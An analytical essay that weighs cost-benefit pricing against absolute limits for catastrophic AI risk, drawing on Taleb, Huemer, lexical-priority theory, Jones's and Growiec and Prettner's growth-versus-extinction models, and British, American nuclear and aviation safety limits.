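Some critics would exclude the worst losses from cost-benefit analysis. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as the loss of a gambler's last dollar or the extinction of a species. By the accumulation formula, a society that keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually suffer it. They treat the cost of ruin as infinite because the harm lasts for ever, so any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They therefore argue that anyone proposing an action that risks ruin should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. In their view, scientific doubt favours caution, because a less certain forecast leaves more room for ruin.

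Taleb and colleagues confine the rule to harm that could spread through a whole system. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because its accidents are local and scientists have studied them extensively. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate them. They reject the complaint that such a rule would stop people from crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. In the example, the rule would cover extinction but probably not the attack, from which the rest of the world could recover.

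The infinite cost is the weakest step. Suppose delaying a model also carried some chance of extinction, because the delay held up a defence against an engineered pandemic. Both choices would then have an infinite expected cost, and the analyst could not rank them. Taleb and colleagues dismiss far-fetched dangers because nature has survived trillions of variations, but advanced AI has no comparable record. They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new technology as a remedy, which would favour delay, but this preference is a rule of thumb that does not follow from their mathematics. The claim that ruin becomes certain also fails if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

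A strict limit does not need an infinite cost either. Kent multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of people alive, so the physicists' 1 in 50 million is consistent with as many as 120 expected deaths. He compares this with official policy on radiation and concludes that the yearly risk of a catastrophe should be no more than about one in a quadrillion, even if future generations count for nothing. The extinction risk in the example is ten billion times higher and amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year. A radiation standard may be too strict for a technology with very large benefits, but people can at least debate that using Kent's method.

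Taleb and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that a series of risks can be unreasonable as a whole even if each risk looks reasonable by itself. This warning supports a lifetime allowance for risk, which a board can adopt without believing that anything has an infinite price.

### Future people and the discount rate

The price of a permanent loss depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of costs and benefits for each year of delay. At a discount rate of r, a loss of L a year forever is valued today at L ÷ r.

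Extinction would prevent roughly 130 million births a year. If an analyst also applies the $10 million price to each of those lives, the loss is $1.3 quadrillion a year.

| Discount rate | Value today of the lost births | Share from births over 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $26 quadrillion | 0.8% |
| 3% | $43 quadrillion | 5% |
| 1% | $130 quadrillion | 37% |

These sums are added to the $80 quadrillion for people alive now. Counting future people raises the cost of extinction by about a third at a 5% discount rate and more than doubles it at 1%. With no discounting, the total is infinite unless the future is finite. If the yearly chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 100,000, humanity could expect to last another 100,000 years, and the lost births would be worth $130 quintillion undiscounted.

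One common reason for discounting is that later generations will probably be richer. Sunstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw no sense in making today's poorer generations pay for the problems of wealthier ones. This argument is reasonable for damage that wealthier people could repair or adapt to, but extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the wealth. Another reason is impatience, which may be a fair basis for decisions about a person's own savings but is a poor reason to care less about a stranger's death because it happens later. Growth can also offset discounting. If the dollar value placed on a life rose by 2% a year along with incomes, a 3% discount rate would have nearly the same effect as a 1% rate with a constant value.

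Analysts sometimes lower the discount rate to allow for irreversibility. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that, under certain conditions, the value of keeping an option open is equivalent to a lower discount rate on future benefits. An analyst who has already counted that value should not also lower the rate for irreversibility.

### What money can carry

Dollars can represent only the parts of irreversibility that change the size or timing of a cost. An analyst can price the chance to learn before a release, the years of risk that follow it, and, given a discount rate, income that is permanently lost. A board that leaves these out will approve some releases that it would reject if its figures included them.

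A dollar figure does not capture irreversibility in Sunstein's second sense, the loss of something that has no substitute. He says such things have finite value. People spend only so much to save a species or protect their children, and public decisions put an implicit price on both. But that price measures what people would give up to avoid the loss, and paying it afterwards doesn't restore what they lost. If the developer sets aside $300 million for an outage and $140 billion for the attack, a dollar account shows both losses as fully covered. The first reserve does make up for the damage, but the second can only rebuild $40 billion of property and compensate the relatives of the 10,000 people killed.

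A risk appetite stated in dollars also hides the difference between mistakes that a board can correct and those it cannot. Directors who set the limit for outages too high will see the losses and can lower it the following year. They could not correct a mistake that led to extinction, so they need to see the probability of extinction over the whole life of the technology, stated separately from any dollar figure.

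## Absolute limits or trade-offs

In the calculations so far, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. A board might decide not to weigh mass death against benefits in this way. It could rank preventing mass death above every other aim, or set a maximum acceptable probability for it. These rules would require very different decisions from the example developer, even though they sound similar.

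### Lexical priority and limits on probability

Lexical priority is a ranking in which no amount of a lower good makes up for any loss of a higher one. The term, which the philosopher John Rawls coined, refers to the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second letter only to break ties. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives each outcome a list of values in order of importance instead of a single number. Outcome A ranks above outcome B if, for some position i in the list,

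uᵢ(A) > uᵢ(B), and uⱼ(A) = uⱼ(B) for every earlier position j

In his example, a death scores (−1, 0) and a mild headache scores (0, −1). A million headaches score (0, −1,000,000), which ranks above one death because its first entry is higher. If the outcome is uncertain, the analyst takes the probability-weighted average of each entry. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a death scores (−0.001, 0), so it also ranks below the million headaches.

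A chance constraint, a term from the mathematics of planning, limits a probability instead. The developer chooses whatever brings the largest expected benefit, provided that

P(catastrophe) ≤ t

An absolute limit rules out any activity whose probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold t, however large the benefit. It gives the developer no credit for reducing the probability further once it is below t. The board's existing dollar limit has this form.

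The safety-first rule that the economist A. D. Roy proposed for investors in 1952 is closer to lexical priority. Investors name a disastrous result and pick the portfolio that makes it least likely, no matter how much average return they give up.

Suppose one release plan has a 1-in-2-million yearly chance of the attack and earns $1 billion, while another has a 1-in-1.5-million chance and earns $10 billion. A developer with a limit of 1 in a million takes the $10 billion, because both plans meet the limit, but a developer that follows lexical priority or Roy's rule gives up $9 billion to lower the yearly chance of the attack by 1 in 6 million.

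### Why some people want absolute limits

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, so a reasonably developed society may not trade away free speech or the vote for higher incomes. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as "side constraints", which people may not violate to reach their goals, whatever those goals are. He argued that a society is not a single person who suffers now and benefits later. If an AI model enriches millions of people and kills 10,000 others, the gains do not compensate those who died. Broome's objection to pricing deaths rests on a similar concern.

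Neither Rawls nor Nozick directly supports an absolute limit on AI risk. Rawls's ranking protects liberties, and he did not design it for small risks of death. Nozick seems to forbid rights violations whatever the consequences, but *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) points to a footnote where Nozick nearly retracts that view.

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or people must never do with it. The organisers' examples included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

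The practical argument for red lines is that they are hard to bargain away. A manager who wants to release a model can nearly always find a lower probability of harm or a larger estimate of the benefits, but neither would override a flat prohibition. Other developers and governments can also check compliance with a prohibition more easily than they can check a cost-benefit analysis.

An absolute limit works best when it forbids an act that people can recognise. A government knows, for example, whether it has given a computer launch authority. A ban on releasing any model that could help someone commit mass murder is harder to apply, because nobody can be certain which models those are. Officials would have to decide how likely the help must be before the ban applies, and would then face the main objection to absolute limits.

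### The objection from small risks

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) traces the objection to Nozick himself, who saw that a theory of absolute rights must explain which risks of violating them are permissible. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) illustrated it with a skier who is about to kill several people. Someone can save them only by killing the skier, but does not know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. A theory that absolutely forbids killing a person who poses a threat by accident needs a threshold for how sure the rescuer must be that the threat is deliberate.

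Huemer extends the problem to every theory with lexical priorities. One possible answer is to rule out any act that carries any chance of the forbidden harm, however small. This would rule out almost every act, since even withholding a model could contribute to a catastrophe that the model might have helped to prevent. A developer with no permissible option could choose the least dangerous one, as strict lexical priority requires. Its profits, and even the cures its model might find, would then matter only if two options carried exactly the same risk, which would almost never happen.

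The opposite answer is that the prohibition applies only when the harm is certain. It would then never forbid anything, because nobody can be certain that a model will cause an attack.

That leaves a cut-off somewhere between zero and certainty. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million a year and the developer has two models, each with an independent 1-in-1.5-million chance of enabling an attack. Either model alone is within the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 750,000 and exceed it, although neither makes the other more dangerous. Huemer finds this paradoxical because, if each of two acts is right whether or not the person does the other, doing both should be right.

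Huemer argues that applying the limit to the total risk across many acts, instead of to each act, would prohibit nearly any justice system. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to run more than some fixed risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the courts will still almost certainly exceed the limit. It is also unclear whose acts count toward the total. If jurors must count the convictions of every other jury, the standard of proof keeps rising. If they count only their own, a jury that had decided an earlier case might need to be 99% sure of guilt when another needs to be only 95% sure.

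This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a cut-off marks the moral boundary for each separate act, but much less so for a board, which can treat the limit as a yearly budget. The board can refuse a second model because the first has used up the allowance, just as it can refuse a second purchase because the money has run out. But it has to apply the limit to all its models together, and if the limit is meant to protect the public, somebody has to divide the allowance among developers.

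A limit on the risk to each individual would avoid some of these difficulties, but Huemer shows that it can give terrible results. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If no individual may face more than a 10% risk, the soldier has to destroy the city to end the war. An AI model could also stay within such a limit while killing many people. If a model were certain to kill 10,000 people a year, chosen at random from 8 billion, each person's yearly risk would be only 1 in 800,000. A board that limits individual risk therefore also needs a limit on total deaths.

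### How defenders reply

Lexical priority can rank options that all carry some risk of death if each option's value is a list, compared starting with the first entry. In Martin Smith's example, a doctor must choose between three drugs that have a 20%, a 1% and a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The first entry is lowest for the most dangerous drug, so that drug ranks last. Critics often assume that lexical priority makes a death infinitely bad. That would give it the same weakness as Taleb's infinite cost of ruin, because nobody could rank two options that both carried some risk.

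*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (Bartha and DesRoches, 2021) uses such lists to express the precautionary principle in decision theory. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) explains that the model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Anyone who would turn down a dollar if it came with any chance of extinction, however small, rejects continuity. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to show how a planner could divide resources among several possible catastrophes.

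These replies show that lexical priority can be coherent and can guide choices between dangers. But a planner who follows it literally would still give up any ordinary benefit for the smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson also warns that the lexical model may lead to paralysis, or permit cycles in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities without giving up ordinary expected utility. As Martin Smith describes their approach, each further headache counts for less than the one before. If the first adds 1 unit of harm, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total always stays below 2 units, so a death that counts for 2 units is worse than any number of headaches.

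The same method can produce a limit on probability. If all the lesser benefits together can never be worth more than B, and the catastrophe costs H, no benefit can justify a chance of catastrophe above

B ÷ H

If a death counted for 2,000 units, for example, no number of prevented headaches could justify a risk of death above 1 in 1,000, but enough of them could justify a smaller risk. The limit follows from the values, so nobody has to choose it separately.

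Martin Smith objects that this treats people's well-being unequally. In the example, the twentieth person's headache counts about 500,000 times less than the first person's, although it hurts just as much. The objection is convincing if the benefits of AI are cures for different people, but it has little force if the benefit is extra income for people who are already rich, because a person's millionth dollar matters less to them than their first.

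Smith prefers to ignore risks below a very small cut-off, so that a person may drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills despite the tiny chance of a fatal crash. Lee-Stronach took a similar approach earlier. But an analyst can make a large risk fall below the cut-off by dividing it into smaller ones. The 1-in-1,000 attack might be split into 10,000 versions, each with its own city, date and method and a 1-in-10-million chance. Smith recognises that cut-offs can make the theory unstable and proposes judging a risk by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how probable it is. That seems a poor fit for AI, where the worst outcomes would be abnormal simply because they have no precedent.

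### Jones's case for trading growth against extinction

Huemer proposes giving the catastrophe a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of catastrophe counts as p × W. Small risks then matter only in proportion to their size, with no sudden jump at a cut-off. This approach also counts the deaths from delay that a one-sided limit leaves out. The drawback is that a big enough benefit can justify any risk, and how big it must be depends on assumptions that nobody can check very well.

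Charles Jones showed how much depends on them in a 2024 paper, before he estimated what society should spend on safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary for non-economists, explains his simplest model. Society runs an advanced AI for T years and then switches it off. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a yearly chance δ of extinction. Society chooses T to maximise

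e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) ÷ ρ

where the first term is the chance of survival, u is the well-being that a given level of consumption brings, c₀ is consumption today, and ρ is the discount rate. The best moment to switch off comes when

u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. If AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the right side is 5, so society should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

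| Risk aversion | Years the AI runs | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

A planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance that AI kills everyone if it would otherwise make everyone 55 times richer. If AI could deliver infinite consumption, that planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. A planner with a coefficient of 2 would accept at most a one-in-seven chance, even for infinite wealth, because today's consumption provides six-sevenths of the greatest possible well-being. This ceiling on well-being creates an absolute limit on acceptable risk without any rule against trade-offs.

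In Jones's model, longer lives, unlike higher incomes, are in the same units as the harm. If AI also made the population grow by 0.5% a year, a 1% extinction risk would count as only 0.5%. The planner with a coefficient of 2 would then run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. A developer that promises cures therefore has a better argument for taking risks than one that promises wealth.

The model assumes that growth stops without AI. In one case in the summary, allowing 2% growth without AI reduces the best running time from 37 years to 15.

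### Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With a takeover, there is a chance p that humanity dies out immediately. Otherwise, growth rises to 30% a year and people live safely. If W₀ is total discounted well-being without the takeover and W₁ is the total after a successful one, the planner accepts the gamble only if

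p < 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

In their baseline, with a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. The middle column of the table gives their results at other levels of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk | With a year of life worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
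| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Much of the fall from 45% to 0.28% comes from an assumption about the level of consumption at which life would have no value, not from risk aversion alone. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 1.5, they already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. The same assumption makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If yearly consumption is $47,000, that is roughly $20 million, which is more than the $10 million to $14 million that government agencies use for a whole statistical life.

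The last column applies Jones's more realistic value to the same model. The acceptable risk still falls as risk aversion rises, but its baseline becomes 16%. According to Growiec and Prettner, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of AI doom at about 10–25%. A limit of 0.28% would rule out AI at every estimate in that range, while a limit of 16% would rule it out only at estimates above 16%.

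They also find that the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date counts for about 0.28% of total well-being, so losing it for certain is no worse than a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. Few people would accept that plan, and a fixed limit on the total chance of extinction would forbid it.

Growiec and Prettner's case for spending more on safety depends less on high risk aversion. Even with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. As with Jones's spending estimates, the right budget depends on how much risk each dollar removes. They also warn that, in practice, the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are less averse to risk than most people.

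### Tiny chances of vast harm

Trade-offs can also let any small risk decide everything. Extinction accounts for most of the expected harm in the example, so cutting its chance by one part in 5,000 would be worth more than preventing the attack altogether. Nobody could detect so small a change in a risk of 1 in 100,000, so a developer could justify neglecting the attack by citing almost any research that might slightly reduce the chance of extinction.

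Counting future people makes this worse. Without discounting, the births that extinction would prevent are worth $130 quintillion. A far-fetched scenario with a 1-in-a-trillion yearly chance of ending humanity would then have an expected cost of $130 million, about as much as the attack. No expert can tell that probability from 1 in a quadrillion, which would make the expected cost a thousand times smaller. Weitzman's theorem gives a similar result, based on the tail of the distribution.

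*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas) shows that abandoning expected utility does not solve the problem. Suppose someone swaps a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one 1,000 times as large, then keeps making similar swaps. Each swap looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000. The paper calls someone who accepts every swap "reckless", because they will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. Someone who refuses at some point is "timid" and will pass up an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

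A ceiling on value or a cut-off for small probabilities is a form of timidity. Timidity is probably the better fault for a board, because its members cannot estimate tiny probabilities. But a cut-off of 1 in a million a year would not exclude extinction in the example, because its chance is ten times that. The board would still need a separate limit for each scenario.

### The price implied by a limit

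Suppose the developer's engineers replace the $40 million safeguard with a three-step programme. Each step makes the attack ten times less likely and costs more than the one before.

| Change in the yearly chance of the attack | Extra cost per year | Expected harm avoided per year | Implied price of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $126 million | $56 billion |
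| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $200 million | $12.6 million | $2.2 trillion |
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | $1 billion | $1.26 million | $111 trillion |

The implied price of the attack is the extra cost divided by the reduction in probability. For the last step, it is $1 billion ÷ 0.000009, or about $111 trillion. The step is worth its cost only if the attack would do at least that much harm.

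The developer already meets the board's existing limit, so that limit requires none of these steps. If the board prices the attack at $140 billion, it pays only for the reduction to 1 in 10,000. If it sets a limit of 1 in a million, a figure that safety regulators have long used, it must fund the whole programme, which costs $1.25 billion a year. Under lexical priority, the developer would complete the programme and keep spending until more money could not lower the risk further.

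The $111 trillion figure shows what the board gives up to meet its limit. The last step prevents an average of 0.09 deaths a year, or one every 11 years, and costs about $11 billion per death prevented, after subtracting the property damage it also prevents. Other safety measures that cost $10 million per death prevented could prevent 100 deaths a year with the same $1 billion. This is a powerful objection if the money would otherwise go to those measures, but a much weaker one if it would go to shareholders, because then meeting the limit reduces their profit rather than the number of lives saved elsewhere.

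The implied price of $111 trillion depends on the cost of the engineering as well as on anyone's values, so it does not show that the directors think an attack would cost that much. If the engineers found a way to take the last step for $10 million a year, the implied price would fall to $1.1 trillion, although the board's limit and its reasons would be the same. Directors might also choose a limit because the victims have not consented to the risk, or because a fixed number is harder for managers to argue with, and an implied price reflects neither reason.

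It also doesn't prove that the limit is a mistake, since the estimates behind it could be wrong. Errors in the probabilities alone would have to be very large to justify the last step. Even if every probability were 100 times too low, that step would avoid $126 million of harm a year, far less than its cost. An error about the worst case could matter more. With extinction priced at $80 quadrillion, the last step would be worth its cost if about one attack in 720 went on to cause extinction. The board can ask its experts how likely that is, but the answer would still depend on the same enormous price that makes tiny chances dominate the calculation.

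For extinction, pricing the harm and setting a strict limit of 1 in a million lead to the same decision. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of extinction was already worth buying, and one that cut it to 1 in a million for $1 billion a year would be worth buying even if the dollar value placed on extinction were 700 times too high. The two approaches conflict over the attack, where directors who insist on 1 in a million should be ready to defend spending $1 billion a year on the final reduction in risk. British safety law takes a position between the two by requiring companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

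## How nuclear, aviation and industrial safety regulators set limits

Safety regulators have combined fixed limits with cost-benefit analysis for decades. They usually set a limit on deaths or failures first, then use money to choose among the options that stay within it. British regulators describe this approach most openly.

### The British bands of tolerability

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, devised its framework for nuclear power after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended publishing guidelines on tolerable risk. Many experts thought the public could not follow risk figures or did not want them. In the 1992 edition of *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, HSE answered that people should have an accurate account of the risks they live with. HSE extended the framework to other industries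 in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty remains |

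HSE combines absolute limits with cost-benefit tests. Its top band rests on the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum protection, and below that band it mainly compares costs with benefits. HSE argues that neither test works alone, because a limit can lead officials to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases and a cost-benefit test sets no upper bound on risk. It also believes that some consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

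The upper limits rarely affect anyone. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, both well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve safety therefore comes from the duty that applies below the limit.

### Gross disproportion

British employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the judgment: "The greater the risk, no doubt, the less will be the weight" given to cost. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction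 in risk.

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as "gross", and HSE has no formula for it. The usual rules of thumb come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested a factor of about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is high.

These factors would change the example developer's decision on a safeguard that costs $80 million a year and prevents $70 million of expected harm. The safeguard fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the developer would have to pay up to $140 million for it with a factor of two, and up to $700 million with a factor of ten. The higher factor seems closer to HSE's intention, since legal guidance in its *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed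 in one go".

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets two questions for an operator: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it? The answers should be mainly engineering arguments. A cost-benefit analysis can support them, but it can't justify an intolerable risk. ONR also doesn't consider whether an operator can afford a measure, whereas a dollar risk appetite usually starts from what the company can afford to lose.

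### F–N curves and the limit for 50 deaths

Under the limits on individual risk, the risk from the attack in the example would be broadly acceptable, because it is only 1 in 800 million a year for each person. Even the risk of extinction, at 1 in 100,000 a year for each person, would fall in the tolerable band.

Regulators therefore also look at the number of people who might die in a single accident. An F–N curve shows, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. It is a loss exceedance curve with deaths in place of dollars. Analysts draw it on logarithmic scales, and a regulator can add a straight line that the curve must not cross.

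HSE fixes one point on such a line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where oil, gas and chemical installations stood close to people's homes. After improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE adopted that judgement as its benchmark.

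An attack that kills 10,000 people is well above the 50-death threshold at which the British limit applies. At 1 in 1,000 a year, it would be five times as frequent as that limit allows, even before the limit is made stricter for larger accidents.

To cover larger accidents, an analyst has to choose the slope of the line. At a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The limit for 10,000 deaths is then

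(1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 1,000,000 a year

The attack's probability is a thousand times higher than this extended limit allows. The experts who disagreed about that probability gave figures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, all of which also exceed the limit. But the lowest estimate would satisfy HSE's original limit for 50 deaths, so it is too high only if the extension is accepted.

### Why the Dutch line is steeper

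Dutch planners have long used a guide line for hazardous sites with a slope of −2, meaning that each tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold fall in frequency. It allows accidents that kill at least ten people once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 once in 10 million years. Extended to 10,000 deaths, the line would allow one accident in 100 billion years, and the attack's frequency would be 100 million times that limit.

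The slope of the line determines how much weight large accidents get. At a slope of −1, every tenfold range of deaths per accident contributes the same expected number of deaths, just as every layer of dollar losses contributed the same amount at a tail exponent of 1. A slope of −2 gives large accidents extra weight, although evidence is mixed on whether the public wants this.

Judging a plant by either line can also mislead. Under the British limit with a slope of −1, a plant whose only accident scenario is 100 deaths at a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year exceeds the limit by 10%, though it would cause an average of only 0.011 deaths a year. A plant just under the line at every point from one death to 1,000 passes, but would cause an average of about 0.075 deaths a year, nearly seven times as many. An F–N line therefore works better as a check on the worst accidents than as a way to rank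 plants.

### Why the 1-in-a-million figure exceeds HSE's intention

HSE gives no slope for its limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* and refers readers elsewhere for methods of extending it. It warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush. A deliberate attack using an AI model is even less like an accident at the Canvey Island installations than those events are.

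The extension also covers a 200-fold increase in deaths. From the British starting point, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be 1 in a million a year with the −1 slope, but 1 in 200 million with the Dutch slope. Extended to extinction, the −1 line would give a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year, and no evidence could confirm that a risk was that low.

HSE's limit applies to one site, pipeline or similar activity that a company assesses as a whole. An AI equivalent might be one model, one developer or the whole industry. The 1-in-a-million figure is best read as a rough comparison with what one government has tolerated. The finding that the attack exceeds the 50-death limit needs no extrapolation, but it still applies a standard for chemical sites to a different kind of hazard.

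### American nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, prompted by the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island. Under these goals, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk that the plant causes a fatal cancer in the surrounding population should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. At American death rates, these goals are roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. Many industry commenters had wanted 1% instead.

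Nobody can measure such small risks directly, so the NRC uses a benchmark for an earlier event, damage to a reactor's core. This should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone, because the containment building may hold the radiation in. The United States has about 94 operating reactors, so if all were exactly at the benchmark, core damage would occur somewhere in the country about once a century.

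*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) points out that the NRC's safety goals are not a regulation. They nevertheless shaped the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers ordering changes to existing plants. The legal minimum is "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it sets that minimum. The NRC can generally require an existing plant to go beyond the minimum only if the change would substantially improve safety and justify its cost.

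To compare the two, the NRC puts a price on radiation dose. A person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of 1,000 people. The price is

value of a statistical life × risk of fatal cancer per person-rem

In 1995 the NRC valued avoiding one person-rem of radiation exposure at $2,000. It reached this figure by multiplying $3 million, the value it used for a statistical life, by 0.00073, the estimated health risk per person-rem, and rounding the result. An NRC policy paper explains that staff later proposed $5,200, based on a statistical life valued at $9.0 million. The NRC (2022) issued the revised policy 27 years after the original and included a method for keeping the dollar value current.

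An out-of-date price can change decisions. Suppose a $700,000 modification would reduce the public's expected radiation dose by ten person-rem a year for 20 years. Ignoring discounting, the benefit is worth $400,000 at the old price and $1.04 million at the proposed one, so the modification is justified only at the proposed price.

### Airliners and one in a billion flight hours

American and European aviation regulators classify each possible failure of an aircraft's systems by its worst effect. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, normally killing many of those on board. The manufacturer must show that each such failure is "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as no more than once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

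Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident in 10 million hours from all systems combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each failure to one in a billion flight hours. European guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

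If each of these failures occurred exactly at the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would suffer a particular one about once in 333 years. With 100 such failures possible, the fleet would have a catastrophe about every three years. A limit per flight hour also allows more accidents as the fleet grows, and a limit on AI risk per query would have the same weakness.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a dollar value on lives when it decides whether to write a new rule, using the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. But a manufacturer normally can't avoid the one-in-a-billion requirement by showing that compliance costs more than that value per life saved.

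### A limit first, then a price

The order of the two tests matters a great deal for the developer's three-step programme to reduce the chance of the attack. The table applies the British rules and uses a factor of ten, the strictest rule of thumb for gross disproportion.

| Step | Cost ÷ expected harm avoided | Chance of the attack afterwards | Within the 50-death limit? | Within the extended limit? |
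|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | No |
| Second | 16 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Third | 794 | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes |

If only HSE's original limit applies, the developer must take the first step and may stop there, because the second costs 16 times its benefit. If the extended limit applies, the developer must complete all three steps or not release the model, and cost ratios matter only after that. Whether the developer spends another $1.2 billion a year therefore depends on which limit applies, and hardly at all on the price put on a life.

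### Arbitrary anchors and doubtful probabilities

The Canvey Island benchmark, the 0.1% goals and the figure of 100 aircraft failures are all judgements that other officials could have made differently. HSE accepts this, describing its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense and its F–N criterion as "a helpful tool if used sensibly". That is a fair defence for a chemical plant, where engineers already know which valves and alarms work and the number is a secondary check. It is weaker for a new technology, where regulators may have little evidence besides the number.

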